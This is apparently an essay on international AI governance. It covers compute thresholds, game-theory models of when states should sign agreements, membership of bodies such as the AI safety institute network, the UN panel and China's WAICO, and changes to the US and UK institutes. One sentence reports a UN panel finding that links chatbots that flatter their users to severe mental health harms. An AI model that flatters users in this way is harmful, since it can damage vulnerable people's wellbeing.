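In the United States, the federal threshold no longer applies, although California adopted the same figure of 10²⁶ operations in a 2025 law. The EU's threshold remains, but the AI Office gained its main enforcement powers only in August 2026. Most companies and officials have had little time to build their work around either figure. The numbers themselves should be fairly easy to align, since the AI Act already allows its threshold to be revised and some researchers want revisions every couple of months.

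The basis for deciding which systems to regulate may be much harder to change. A government can regulate an AI system based on the computing power used to train it, its performance on tests, or what a customer uses it for. This choice resembles the one between regulating process and regulating product in GM crops, and it determines which companies must comply and what skills a regulator needs. The twenty middle powers discussed at the start already differ on it. If the GM case is a guide, governments should give this choice more attention than the exact threshold, before a serious accident makes the public loyal to one option.

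European rules could spread in the meantime. Training a separate model for Europe would be expensive, and a developer that has tested and documented a model for the AI Office can reuse much of that work elsewhere. But a developer can also withhold a model from the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with a new model that handled both images and text, blaming unpredictable regulation. Other governments would also gain less than from an agreement, because the documents a company gives the AI Office do not automatically reach regulators in Canada or South Korea.

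The European market has the least influence where governments are most likely to need an enforceable agreement. The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, and a state that builds such a system for itself has no European sales to lose.

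## The argument over agreeing before the facts are known

The case for early agreement is simplest when governments already know which rule they need, but with a new technology they often do not. The British historian of science David Collingridge described the resulting dilemma in 1980. While a technology is young, governments can still change its course, but they know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

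*Social Control of Technological Risks* compares this dilemma with forty years of experience and concludes that it is real but seldom crippling. Governments have often coped well with new technologies that cause harm in familiar ways, such as a novel factory process that emits gases regulators already understand. They have also done well with aviation and nuclear power, where expert operators can build in several layers of protection. Three features make risks harder to manage, and AI arguably has all of them: the mechanism of harm is new, the harm depends on how people respond, and the technology is a loose collection of capabilities.

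Collingridge was writing about the control of technology in general. In international negotiations, however, uncertainty about a technology can make agreement easier, because a government that does not know what the technology will do also does not know whether a common rule will help or hurt its own country.

### When ignorance helps states agree

Suppose that under a common rule one of two states will gain 6 and the other will lose 2, and each is equally likely to be the winner. Before they know their roles, each expects to gain (6 − 2)/2 = 2, so both sign. Once they know, the loser refuses unless the winner pays it at least 2. The winner could pay up to 6 without ending up worse off, so a deal is still possible, but they have to negotiate the amount.

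Signing early does not remove the loss, and the loser may still withdraw when the facts emerge. Signing early therefore helps only if withdrawing would leave the loser worse off by more than 2, perhaps through damage to its reputation or trade.

Economists have studied this effect mainly in environmental treaties. Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, modelled three countries that decide first whether to join an agreement and then how much pollution to cut. The countries know the total benefit of cuts but not each country's share. Every country enjoys the cleaner air whether or not it joins, so each has a reason to stay out.

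A three-country example, using the payoffs in Finus and Pintassilgo's *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, shows how the model works. Each unit of pollution cut anywhere is worth 1 to one country, 2 to another and 3 to the third. Cutting y units costs a country y²/2. Members of the agreement choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, while an outsider considers only itself. If all three join, each cuts 6 units.

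| A country's benefit per unit | Its payoff if all three join | Its payoff if it alone stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown (2 on average) | 18 | 18 |
| 1 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 36 | 22.5 |

Once the country with the lowest benefit knows its position, it leaves, because it gets 18 from the group's cuts but pays 6²/2 = 18 for its own. The other two cannot sustain an agreement by themselves, because the middle country would get 9.5 inside it and 10 outside. The combined payoff falls from 54 to 29. Na and Shin concluded that coalitions are more likely to form the earlier countries negotiate, and that better scientific information may therefore do harm.

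The result is fragile. Before the countries know their benefits, each does equally well inside and outside the agreement, and the model assumes that a country in that position joins. Even a small membership fee would make staying out the better choice. Full membership also depends on there being only three countries in the world. With these payoffs and equal expectations, an agreement never holds more than three members, so among twenty countries, seventeen would stay out.

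Payments can also undo the result. In the example, the three members earn 54 together and need only 51 to match what each could get by leaving, so the country that gains most could pay the one that gains least to stay. Finus and Pintassilgo found that with such payments and ten or more countries, the total payoff was higher if states learned their positions before joining. Learning also raised the total when states were unsure only about the size of the benefits, which all would share equally.

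Kolstad and Ulph (2008), in *Learning and international environmental agreements*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about that kind of shared uncertainty. In their model, each of N identical countries chooses whether to pollute. Polluting gives a country a benefit of 1 and harms every country, including itself, by γ, which is between 1/N and 1. Each country gains by polluting, but all would be better off if none did.

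Members of an agreement act as a group, so n members stop polluting only if the harm that one member's pollution does to the group, nγ, is at least 1. A stable agreement has the smallest membership that meets this condition, because in a larger one a member could leave and the rest would still stop polluting. When pollution does more harm to each member, fewer members are needed to meet the condition, so the stable agreement is smaller.

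Suppose there are ten countries, and γ is equally likely to be 0.22 or 0.6. If every country polluted, the expected total payoff would be −31, and if none did, it would be 0. The outcome with an agreement depends on when the countries learn the true value of γ.

| Countries learn γ | Members | Expected total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| After all decisions | 3 | −21.7 |
| Before deciding whether to join | 5 if harm is low, 2 if high | −23 |
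| After joining but before deciding whether to pollute | 2 | −26 |

In this example, countries do best if they never learn how severe the harm is in time to act on it, but no one could adopt that as a policy. Of the two realistic options, learning first and then joining (−23) is better than joining now and learning later (−26). If countries join first, a larger and better agreement can also form, but only if the chance of low harm is at least 80 percent.

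Kolstad and Ulph stress that their model is meant to isolate strategic forces, not to predict what treaties will do. Their pessimism about information stems largely from the all-or-nothing choice, which prevents a country from using what it learns to choose a better level of effort, whereas in Finus and Pintassilgo's model it can. Other studies have had mixed results. In *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, Fujita extended Na and Shin's model to any number of countries and found that it made little difference whether they negotiated before or after learning. In *Providing Global Public Goods under Uncertainty*, Boucher and Bramoullé (2010) found that when countries try to reduce a shared harm, removing uncertainty beforehand may greatly improve the outcome.

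The models support only the claim that ignorance can help states agree when they do not know who will win and cannot easily compensate the losers. In AI, governments already know a good deal about who has most to lose from limits on frontier development, because most frontier developers are American. They know much less about which country will suffer the first serious accident, or whose companies will be ahead in ten years. That ignorance could still help them agree on a rule for reporting accidents and assisting victims, but probably not on a cap on the most capable models.

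### What waiting is worth

The opposite argument is that waiting lets governments avoid rules they turn out not to need. Suppose a rule costs 4 and would prevent harm of 12, but there is only a one-half chance that the technology is harmful. Signing now is worth 12/2 − 4 = 2. Governments that wait until they know will sign only if the technology is harmful. If d is the harm done in the meantime, waiting is worth

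(12 − d − 4)/2 = (8 − d)/2,

which is more than 2 if d is below 4.

Signing now is less risky if governments can drop the rule when the technology proves harmless. If that reduces their total loss in the harmless case from 4 to 2, signing now is worth 8/2 − 2/2 = 3, and waiting is better only if d is below 2.

Both calculations assume that governments can still agree after waiting. If the probability that they can is q, waiting is worth q(8 − d)/2. With d = 1, waiting beats a permanent rule only if q is above 4/7, or about 57 percent. It beats a rule that governments can drop only if q is above 6/7, or about 86 percent. Rising switching costs reduce q, so the value of waiting depends partly on how quickly national rules become hard to change.

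Climate economists have argued for decades over whether to act now or learn more first. According to Kolstad and Ulph's review of that work, waiting makes sense if governments can undo the damage later, but greenhouse gases would take about a thousand years to return to pre-industrial levels. Investment in cleaner equipment is also hard to reverse, which is a reason to wait. In some models, the best policy today is therefore slightly weaker than it would be if nobody expected to learn more.

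*Learning and climate change* (O'Neill, Crutzen and colleagues, 2006), however, reported a clear consensus in new research that the prospect of learning does not justify postponing cuts in emissions. Kolstad and Ulph were among its seventeen authors, so their doubts about the value of information did not lead them to advocate delay.

The harm done while governments wait probably varies more among AI systems than between AI and some other technologies. A company can withdraw a hosted chatbot that gives bad medical advice, so a year's delay may do fairly little harm. But nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. In the example, waiting is worth nothing when d reaches 8, even if governments learn everything and agree at once.

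### Why lasting rules provoke harder bargaining

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues against sorting international issues into coordination problems and enforcement problems, because almost every attempt at cooperation involves both. States first bargain over which agreement to adopt, then have to make each other keep it. The longer they expect the agreement to last, the easier it is to enforce, because cheats have more to lose. But better terms are also worth more in a longer-lasting agreement, so states hold out longer to get them.

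In Fearon's model, two states must choose one of two deals, and each prefers a different one. Cooperation creates a benefit of 1 a year for them to divide. Let D be the extra amount a state gets each year under its preferred deal, c₁ and c₂ the two states' yearly losses without a deal, and r the rate at which they discount the future. If neither gives in at once, the expected delay in years is

D / (r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − D)).

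With D = 1 and losses of 5 each, this comes to 1/(10r). States that discount the future by 10 percent a year take one year on average to agree, while states that discount it by 2 percent take five, even though they lose just as much each year without an agreement.

Trade talks fit the pattern. In the Kennedy Round, governments made the crucial concessions in May 1967, just before the US president's authority to negotiate expired. In the later Uruguay Round, they let deadlines pass while the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to move on farm subsidies. Fearon also contrasts border disputes, which can last for generations, with joint action to steady a currency, which governments often arrange quickly because its purpose is short-lived.

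These comparisons are suggestive, but Fearon did not test the theory systematically. The theory also depends heavily on the assumption that only two deals are possible. If states can compromise between the two and know each other's costs, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement. In talks among many states, the others may also go ahead without a state that holds out.

Fearon's argument implies that states have little reason to fight over an early agreement they do not expect anyone to enforce, and may sign something vague for political reasons. This would help explain why eleven parties could sign the Seoul statement on AI safety science within about six months of the first institutes' creation. Quick agreement on a text without obligations is weak evidence of how quickly the same governments could agree on binding limits.

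### Many regulators or one institution

Separate regulators can also learn by trying different rules. Suppose there are five approaches to regulating AI, each with a 30 percent chance of working well. A common body that picks one has a 30 percent chance of success. If five regulators each try a different approach, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83.

The case for letting countries try different rules first overstates the benefit if regulators copy each other, and AI regulators do tend to draw on the same few international reference points. To learn from the differences, regulators also have to recognise which approach worked and then adopt it. The United States and Europe had decades of experience with different rules for GM crops and mostly used it to defend the rules they had. And when harm crosses borders, a failed experiment also harms countries that did not choose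 to run it.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to compare one central AI institution with many separate ones. The considerations it raises do not all favour the same option.

| Consideration | Favours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One institution | The WTO became so strong that environmental negotiators avoided trade measures |
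| Cost of taking part | One institution | Poorer states struggle to keep up with hundreds of environmental agreements |
| Speed | Many institutions | The Kyoto Protocol on climate took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force |
| Ability to adapt | Many institutions | The International Labour Organization had great difficulty reforming its rule-making in the 1990s |
| Participation of major powers | Many institutions | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the US could join |
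| Choice of forum | Either | Campaigners won a landmine ban by leaving a slow forum, but states can also move an issue to a toothless one |
| Consistent policy | Either | Separate trade treaties eventually merged into the WTO, but only after decades |

Cihon and colleagues also compare the speed of two trade negotiations. Tariff talks among 19 countries took eight months in 1947, while the Uruguay Round took 91 months with 125 parties. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the number of parties, because the later talks covered far more than tariffs. Their argument about new technologies is more relevant to AI. They say states find it hard to agree on a new technology when a few of them have much more at stake, or when companies know much more than governments.

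Cihon and colleagues concluded that design matters more than the number of institutions, and that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They advised that, before deciding whether to centralise, governments should watch whether separate bodies contradicted one another, worked together and filled gaps.

How many institutions to create is a separate question from when to create them. Governments could create several specialised international bodies early, or merge national systems into one body decades from now. The adaptability argument counts mainly against founding a single powerful institution while its task is still unclear. It counts much less against a loose network such as the one the AI safety institutes formed, which has few fixed procedures that could become outdated.

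### Making early agreements easier to correct

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) notes that Collingridge criticised the dilemma himself and proposed ways to keep a technology controllable. Genus and Stirling list several, including keeping more than one technical option open and choosing systems that tolerate mistakes. The general idea is to make decisions that people can easily correct. Cihon and colleagues apply similar thinking to institutions, and suggest regular renegotiation, modules that members can add later, broad principles in place of detailed rules, and sunset clauses.

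A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless the members renew it. A review clause makes them reconsider the rule on a fixed date but leaves it in force unless they agree to change it. If the members deadlock, the rule therefore lapses under a sunset clause, which favours its opponents, but continues under a review clause, which favours its supporters, much as delay favoured the United States under Intelsat's interim agreement.

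Sunset clauses limit the harm a mistake can do, as in the example where the option to drop a rule raised the value of signing from 2 to 3. They should also shorten the bargaining, by Fearon's argument, because less depends on the first set of terms.

But a sunset clause can remove the benefit of agreeing before the facts are known. In the example where one state gains 6 and the other loses 2, the loser would let the rule lapse once it knew its position. A better clause would end the rule only if most members, or an independent panel, found the technology harmless, so that no state could leave just because it was the loser. The two states could also agree at the start that the winner will pay the loser 4. Each would then gain 2 whichever one won, and the winner would still prefer paying to letting the rule lapse.

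Rules that expire soon are also harder to enforce. In the earlier example of two states that promise to restrain their developers, each keeps its word only if it gives next year's gain a weight of at least 1/3. If the weight is 0.6 but the agreement has only a 50 percent chance of renewal each year, the effective weight falls to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and both states cheat. Sunset clauses therefore suit reporting formats and test procedures better than restrictions on dangerous development, for which a long agreement with frequent reviews seems safer.

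Governments can also agree on testing methods before they agree on rules, as the AI safety institutes have begun to do. A shared test doesn't commit any state to a limit, so states have less reason to fight over it, and they can use it to compare the results of different national rules. But it may also reveal who would lose from a common limit, which makes agreement harder in Na and Shin's model. On balance, shared tests are still worth having, because they mostly reveal how dangerous an AI model is, which matters to everyone.

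The greater risk is that governments agree only on methods, as the OECD countries did with GM organisms in 1986. Setting a deadline for deciding what to do with the test results would make that less likely, though governments could miss the deadline, as they did in the Uruguay Round.

### Whether fast progress favours signing or waiting

Fast AI progress increases the harm that can occur in a year of waiting, but it may also reveal the facts sooner. In the waiting example, suppose harm builds up at 1 a year and governments need three years to learn whether the technology is dangerous. The total harm during the wait, d, is then 3, and waiting is worth 2.5, compared with 2 for signing a permanent rule. If everything happens twice as fast, harm builds up at 2 a year for a year and a half, so d is still 3 and the values of waiting and signing stay the same.

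The better choice depends on whether governments' understanding keeps pace with the harm. If harm builds up four times as fast but governments learn only twice as fast, d rises to 6, waiting is worth only 1, and signing is better. The evidence on AI points in this direction, since developers replace models much faster than the institutes' network publishes guidance on testing them. Some of what governments learn about one model may also not apply to the next.

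A detailed rule signed today may soon be out of date. The Kyoto Protocol took eleven years to negotiate and enter into force. If a treaty that fixed a computing threshold took as long, it would probably govern models that nobody still used. This favours agreeing early on things that should outlast any one model, such as a duty to report serious accidents, access for evaluators and a procedure for changing thresholds. The thresholds can be set later or changed often.

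Fast progress may make it harder to agree on limits for the leading developers. A state has reason to settle soon if it expects to lose its lead, as the United States did over satellites. But if it expects AI to make its lead permanent, it has much to gain from holding out, and Fearon's model suggests that it will.

Governments can still shorten the delay by drafting an agreement before they are willing to sign it, much as the IAEA's guidelines on nuclear accidents were ready before Chernobyl. A draft on AI accidents would take little work to prepare and would bind nobody until governments adopted it.

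## Which countries should belong at the founding

Governments that want to draft an AI agreement early must decide who should take part. A small group with similar views can agree on a lot, but its rules bind only its members. A body open to every state can cover the whole world, though usually with weaker rules. Governments have already created both kinds for AI. The network of AI safety institutes has ten members and leaves out China. The UN has set up a scientific panel and a forum for all its members, and China has founded an organisation that it says any state may join.

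### Strict rules for a few or weak rules for everyone

Suppose five states are negotiating how strict a safety rule should be, on a scale where 0 means no rule. Their preferred levels are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and each votes against any rule stricter than it prefers.

| Founders | Votes needed | Strictest rule they can pass |
|---|---|---|
| All five | All five | 2 |
| All five | Two-thirds (four) | 4 |
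| All five | Simple majority (three) | 6 |
| The three strictest | All three | 6 |

If every state must consent, the rule can be no stricter than the most reluctant state will accept. The three strictest states could instead found the body alone, agree on a strictness level of 6, and invite the others to join on those terms.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that the states keenest to cooperate should go first and admit others later, as the others come to want similar things. Cooperation can then go deeper than if everyone had joined at the start, because the reluctant states are absent when the founders set the terms. If later changes need everyone's consent, newcomers also cannot weaken the rule once they join. In the example, the states that want 8 and 10 would veto any cut below 6, but the newcomers could veto any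 increase.

European integration grew roughly this way. Six countries wrote the first common rules, including those on medicines, and later members had to accept existing European law when they joined.

A club will probably stay small if it offers reluctant states little in return for accepting a stricter rule than they want. The state that wants 4 would have to accept a rule of 6. If each extra point is a loss of 1 for that state, membership must bring it more than 2 in other benefits, such as access to the members' markets or technology. The state that wants 2 would need more than 4.

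A universal body need not be weak, because majority voting reaches the same level of 6 with every country as a member. But governments rarely let others outvote them on security, and a state that loses a vote may leave.

### What outsiders can do

A club's rules don't bind states outside it. Suppose those states follow no rule at all, and let s be the share of the world's frontier AI development that takes place inside the club. If the club adopts a rule with a strictness of 6, the average strictness across all development is 6s. A universal rule with a strictness of 2 gives an average of 2, so the club achieves a higher average only if s is above 1/3.

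For AI, the founding members' share of frontier development depends mostly on whether the United States and China join. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN panel's figures showing that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent. The table uses those shares as a rough measure of frontier development.

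| Members | Rule | Share of development covered | Average strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 2 | 100% | 2.0 |
| All except China | 6 | 85% | 5.1 |
| All except the US | 6 | 25% | 1.5 |
| All except the US and China | 6 | 10% | 0.6 |

On this measure, a strict club without China could still do better than a weak universal rule, but one without the United States could not. The calculation overstates the club's advantage if developers move to non-member countries.

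For some dangers, the laxest country matters more than the average, as when a single developer could release a model that helps anyone make a pathogen. The universal rule guarantees a minimum of 2 in every country, while the club sets no minimum outside its borders.

Excluded states may also build a rival body. Guey and colleagues use the term "competitive regime creation", from the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane, for dissatisfied states founding new institutions to challenge the rules of existing ones. The two bodies' different methods could then become hard to change, as separate national rules do.

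Opening a body to everyone does not guarantee that the important states will join. Before deep-sea mining was possible, states set up the International Seabed Authority to prevent conflict over it. The Authority did not have weighted voting and failed to bring in the United States, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*. But the US, China, Russia, India and the EU all belong to ITER, a project to develop fusion energy. The EU has about 45 percent of ITER's votes, and many decisions must be unanimous. Rivals can evidently share a project when its purpose is narrow and the voting terms suit them.

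Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would choose founding members by their willingness to cooperate. That works well for an agreement on shared testing methods, but an agreement to limit frontier development must also include the countries able to do the dangerous work. If those countries are unwilling, the others can still prepare rules, but they cannot contain the danger on their own.

### The Network and China

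The Network is the clearest example of a club in AI governance, and Guey and colleagues classify it as one that admits members based on shared values. China attended the Bletchley summit in 2023 and signed its declaration, but it was not a party to the Seoul statement or a founding member of the Network.

A small membership has practical advantages. Ten members could organise a joint test within months and discuss methods that would be dangerous to publish. Friendly governments also find it easier to admit mistakes to one another, as Singapore did when it corrected its score in the pilot.

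The argument for admitting China is that a common measurement system is less useful if the second-largest AI power measures differently. Chinese research institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in early 2025 as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 a Chinese state research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their testing resources. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which researchers from Beijing and Cambridge led, calls for coordinated safety tests that yield "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence", and the Network's members want much the same.

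The main objection to including China concerns trust. The most useful tests cover cyberattacks and biological weapons, and their questions could help an attacker or let a developer train its model to pass. American officials might also share less, or leave, if China joined. The Network would then lose more than it gained, because it needs the United States more than it needs any other member.

The Network doesn't require members to share anything, which reduces the risk of leaks. But members will probably share less if they expect a rival to read it. A joint exercise with China on a less sensitive subject, such as how well safeguards work in different languages, looks like a better start than full membership. The Network has already tested models in Mandarin without China, and Chinese evaluators could check those results without seeing any material on weapons.

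Some cooperation doesn't require membership. Chinese evaluators can use the Network's published guidance, and the institutes can download and test China's open-weight models. Neither step would give the institutes access to unreleased Chinese models or to what Chinese officials know about accidents, so that access would still have to be negotiated.

### The UN panel and the Geneva meeting

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies open to the whole world. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society. The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and the journalist Maria Ressa.

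The panel presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues summarise its central warning as being that policymakers need scientific evidence, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind. It also documented links between severe mental health harms and chatbots that flatter their users.

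According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, most of them voluntary. The panel attributed the gap between countries to unequal ability to influence AI's development as well as unequal access. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July. It was open to all 193 UN members, and more than 170 countries sent representatives, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). UN Secretary-General António Guterres set out four priorities, which the sustainable development research institute IISD lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency.

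More than 1,500 written submissions had come in beforehand. In them, governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A body open to all countries will therefore spend much of its time on the capacity its members lack, even if the countries with the most advanced AI would prefer to discuss frontier risks.

The meeting produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a regulator above them, but it adopted no limits on AI. Costa Rica suggested aiming for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House has a modest and sensible list of what this could include, with shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. These are mostly coordination problems, which a large body can handle.

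Some participants in an expert discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised saw the Geneva talks as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found them abstract and the next steps unclear. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the Dialogue has only one more meeting scheduled, in New York in May 2027. Neither the secretary-general nor any single government can close the Dialogue, because the General Assembly created it. But it could lose money and attention, and one more two-day meeting leaves little time to settle even a common format.

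### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to found China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists the eight countries that signed later, on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

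SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists WAICO's 37 members by region: 16 in Asia (where it counts Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the US, India or any EU country.

Signing an agreement usually commits a state to little until it ratifies. The Standing Committee of China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November (full text in 北京日报, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later, China's Foreign Ministry spokesperson counted 38 founding members and described China as "taking the lead" in ratifying (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026*, 2026). No other ratification seems to have followed by early December, nor any announcement that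 the agreement is in force. President Xi Jinping had said in July that WAICO had come into being. That was true politically, but the organization probably did not yet exist in law.

The agreement gives WAICO the broad aim of promoting cooperation on AI and steering AI development in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". SESEC lists three priorities: helping developing countries build capacity, matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work on AI. None of these involves testing frontier models or enforcing limits on them.

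WAICO has a council of member states, which takes decisions, and a secretariat, which carries them out. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that two-thirds of the members must be present for the council to decide, and that it decides by consensus. If every effort at consensus fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt a decision. If all 38 founders ratify, at least 26 must attend. If only 26 do, 18 of them, fewer than half the members, could decide for the organisation.

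On paper, WAICO can act more easily than a body that always needs unanimity, and China has no weighted vote of the kind the United States had in Intelsat. China's influence will come instead from having proposed the organisation, hosting its headquarters, and having far more AI technology to offer than any other member. The chairperson's powers are still undefined, and it is unclear how far a council decision would bind a government at home.

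Tanner and colleagues report that several experts thought WAICO was more about appearances than commitments. Ten of the first 29 signatories were African, so the experts' criticism that it had few African participants was too harsh. Their complaint about commitments is stronger, and will remain so until WAICO spends money, trains officials or publishes shared technical work.

### Fifteen arrangements compared

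Guey and colleagues examined where WAICO fits by comparing it with fourteen other AI governance arrangements. They chose prominent examples from four groups: Western-led bodies, UN bodies, regional strategies from the Global South, and Chinese initiatives. Besides the score for formal structure, they recorded how each admits members, rated its breadth from 0 (a narrow club) to 1 (universal), and measured the priorities in its founding text. Their index is

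orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

Each item scores 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on how much the text emphasises it, so the index can range from −2 to +3. A body that fully stresses sovereignty and development, partly stresses openness and rights, and does not stress safety would score 2.5 − 0.5 = +2.

| Arrangement | Who may join | Breadth | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
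| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | 1.00 | +2.0 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | Any state | 1.00 | +1.5 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | 1.00 | +1.0 |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Any state | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| Statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies | Club members | 0.40 | +2.0 |
| The Network | States with shared values | 0.25 | −1.0 |
| EU AI Act | EU members | 0.33 | −2.0 |

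Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be the first standing organisation to combine universal membership, no test of values and a focus on development. Western-led bodies generally have narrower membership and emphasise rights and safety. None of the eight in the sample makes development a central goal, and six score zero on it.

The position is less empty than this conclusion suggests. UNESCO's recommendation is open to all and scores +1.0, only half a point below China's earlier initiative, and a different judgment on a single item could give the two the same score. Guey and colleagues chose the fifteen cases and both scales themselves, and they did not test whether independent coders would give the same scores. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which is a good reason for others to repeat the coding but does not make it wrong.

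The study was finished in June 2026, before anyone had signed the agreement, so its score of 1 out of 5 for WAICO's formal structure is out of date. The agreement provides a charter, a secretariat, voting rules and a list of members, which would raise the score to 4 before counting any budget. WAICO's score would then be higher than the Network's 3, even though the Network has published joint tests and WAICO has only begun to organise itself.

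The signing allows an early check on three predictions by Guey and colleagues. They expected WAICO to attract mainly developing countries and to impose no test of values, and both predictions appear correct. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, a group linked to the OECD. That prediction holds too, since only three of the 37 signatories on SESEC's list (Brazil, Senegal and Serbia) also belong to the Partnership.

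### What governments want from membership

Western governments have reasonable arguments for choosing partners by shared values, since they want AI rules to protect individual rights and hesitate to give sensitive test results to governments they do not trust. Ludovika, a Hungarian university publication, attributes the EU's absence from WAICO to the gap between the EU's binding law and WAICO's approach. A contributor to CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, called Serbia's membership "a wake-up call" because it gave early European support to an alternative not based on rights.

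China argues that clubs leave most of the world out. According to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), it presents its low-cost open models as a public good that could narrow global inequality. It also says that the UN should be the main venue for global rules. The complaint about exclusion is fair. Meyer (2024), in *The first international treaty on AI governance*, cites a UN finding that seven states had joined all the AI governance initiatives under review and 118 had joined none. But a body with open membership may still adopt standards written by a few countries. SESEC asks whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards. The Network's first guidance similarly started from an American draft.

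Developing countries want more than a choice between two leaders. Chatham House describes their dilemma as a choice between closed American systems and open-weight Chinese models, neither of which they fully control. Several are joining groups on both sides. Kenya belongs to both the Network and WAICO. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement three weeks after joining Pax Silica, an American-led group on the supply of chips and minerals. Such countries can compare the two sides' offers and could pass methods from one to the other, provided neither side makes them choose.

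### Whether expertise should come before membership

A government gains little from a seat in an international body if it cannot judge the body's work. Without its own evaluators, a government would probably have accepted the Farsi score that Canada's team questioned in the Network's test of AI agents. It would also struggle to propose a different test, so it would tend to vote for methods that better-equipped members designed.

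On this view, states should build national expertise first, and many still have much to build. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness for frontier AI, using public information up to August 2026. Most did fairly well on institutions but worse on technical evaluation and on checking compliance. Fewer than 30 percent, or at most seven countries, had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment may have missed work that governments keep secret, but such work is unlikely to account for most of the gap.

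States acquire expertise by taking part. Germany and the United States joined the metre bureau years before they opened their national physics laboratories. Kenya and Singapore learned more from participating in the Network than they could have from reading a finished report. Kenya gained practice by writing tasks for the exercise on agents, and Singapore corrected its scoring by comparing logs with other institutes.

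The history suggests that membership improves a country's technical skills if it already has some. The early members of the metre bureau already had offices for weights and measures, and Singapore already had a team that could run the test. A country that sends only diplomats to meetings will probably learn the vocabulary of AI testing but not how to do it.

Waiting for every state to catch up would leave the early decisions to a few rich countries, and those decisions might be hard to change by the time the others were ready. ICH offers a useful compromise in how it admits medicines regulators, requiring them to follow a few guidelines when they join and more within five years. An AI body could ask each new member for a small team that can repeat one published test, give the member several years to do more, and pay for poorer members' training and computing from a common fund.

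## Whether built-in cooperation survives rivalry and changes of government

A country that trains its own evaluators and joins a common body still depends on the other members staying in it. Since the first AI safety institutes opened in November 2023, the United States has changed president, Britain has changed prime minister twice, and the American government has come to treat AI largely as a race against China. If a founding mandate makes cooperation last, the institutes' international duties should have survived these changes. Britain's mostly did, but the American institute's duty to work with allies lasted only nineteen months.

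### New names and a new American mandate

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team, which it runs with the Home Office. Its main work had always been testing advanced models for dangerous capabilities, and this changed little. It kept its foreign partners and led part of the Network's exercise on AI agents that year.

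The American institute changed more fundamentally. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2023 the department had wanted the institute to align its work with institutes in allied countries. It now told the centre to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", some of which were its partners in the Network, and to secure American dominance of international AI standards. The centre would also assess rival countries' AI, and in September 2025 it published tests in which it found models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones.

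The centre kept much of its technical work, including voluntary agreements with developers and testing for cybersecurity and biological weapons risks. But the institute's first director had left in February 2025, and the Americans took no part in the exercise on AI agents, whose results came out a month after the new mandate. Planning must have started before the mandate, so the mandate may not explain their absence.

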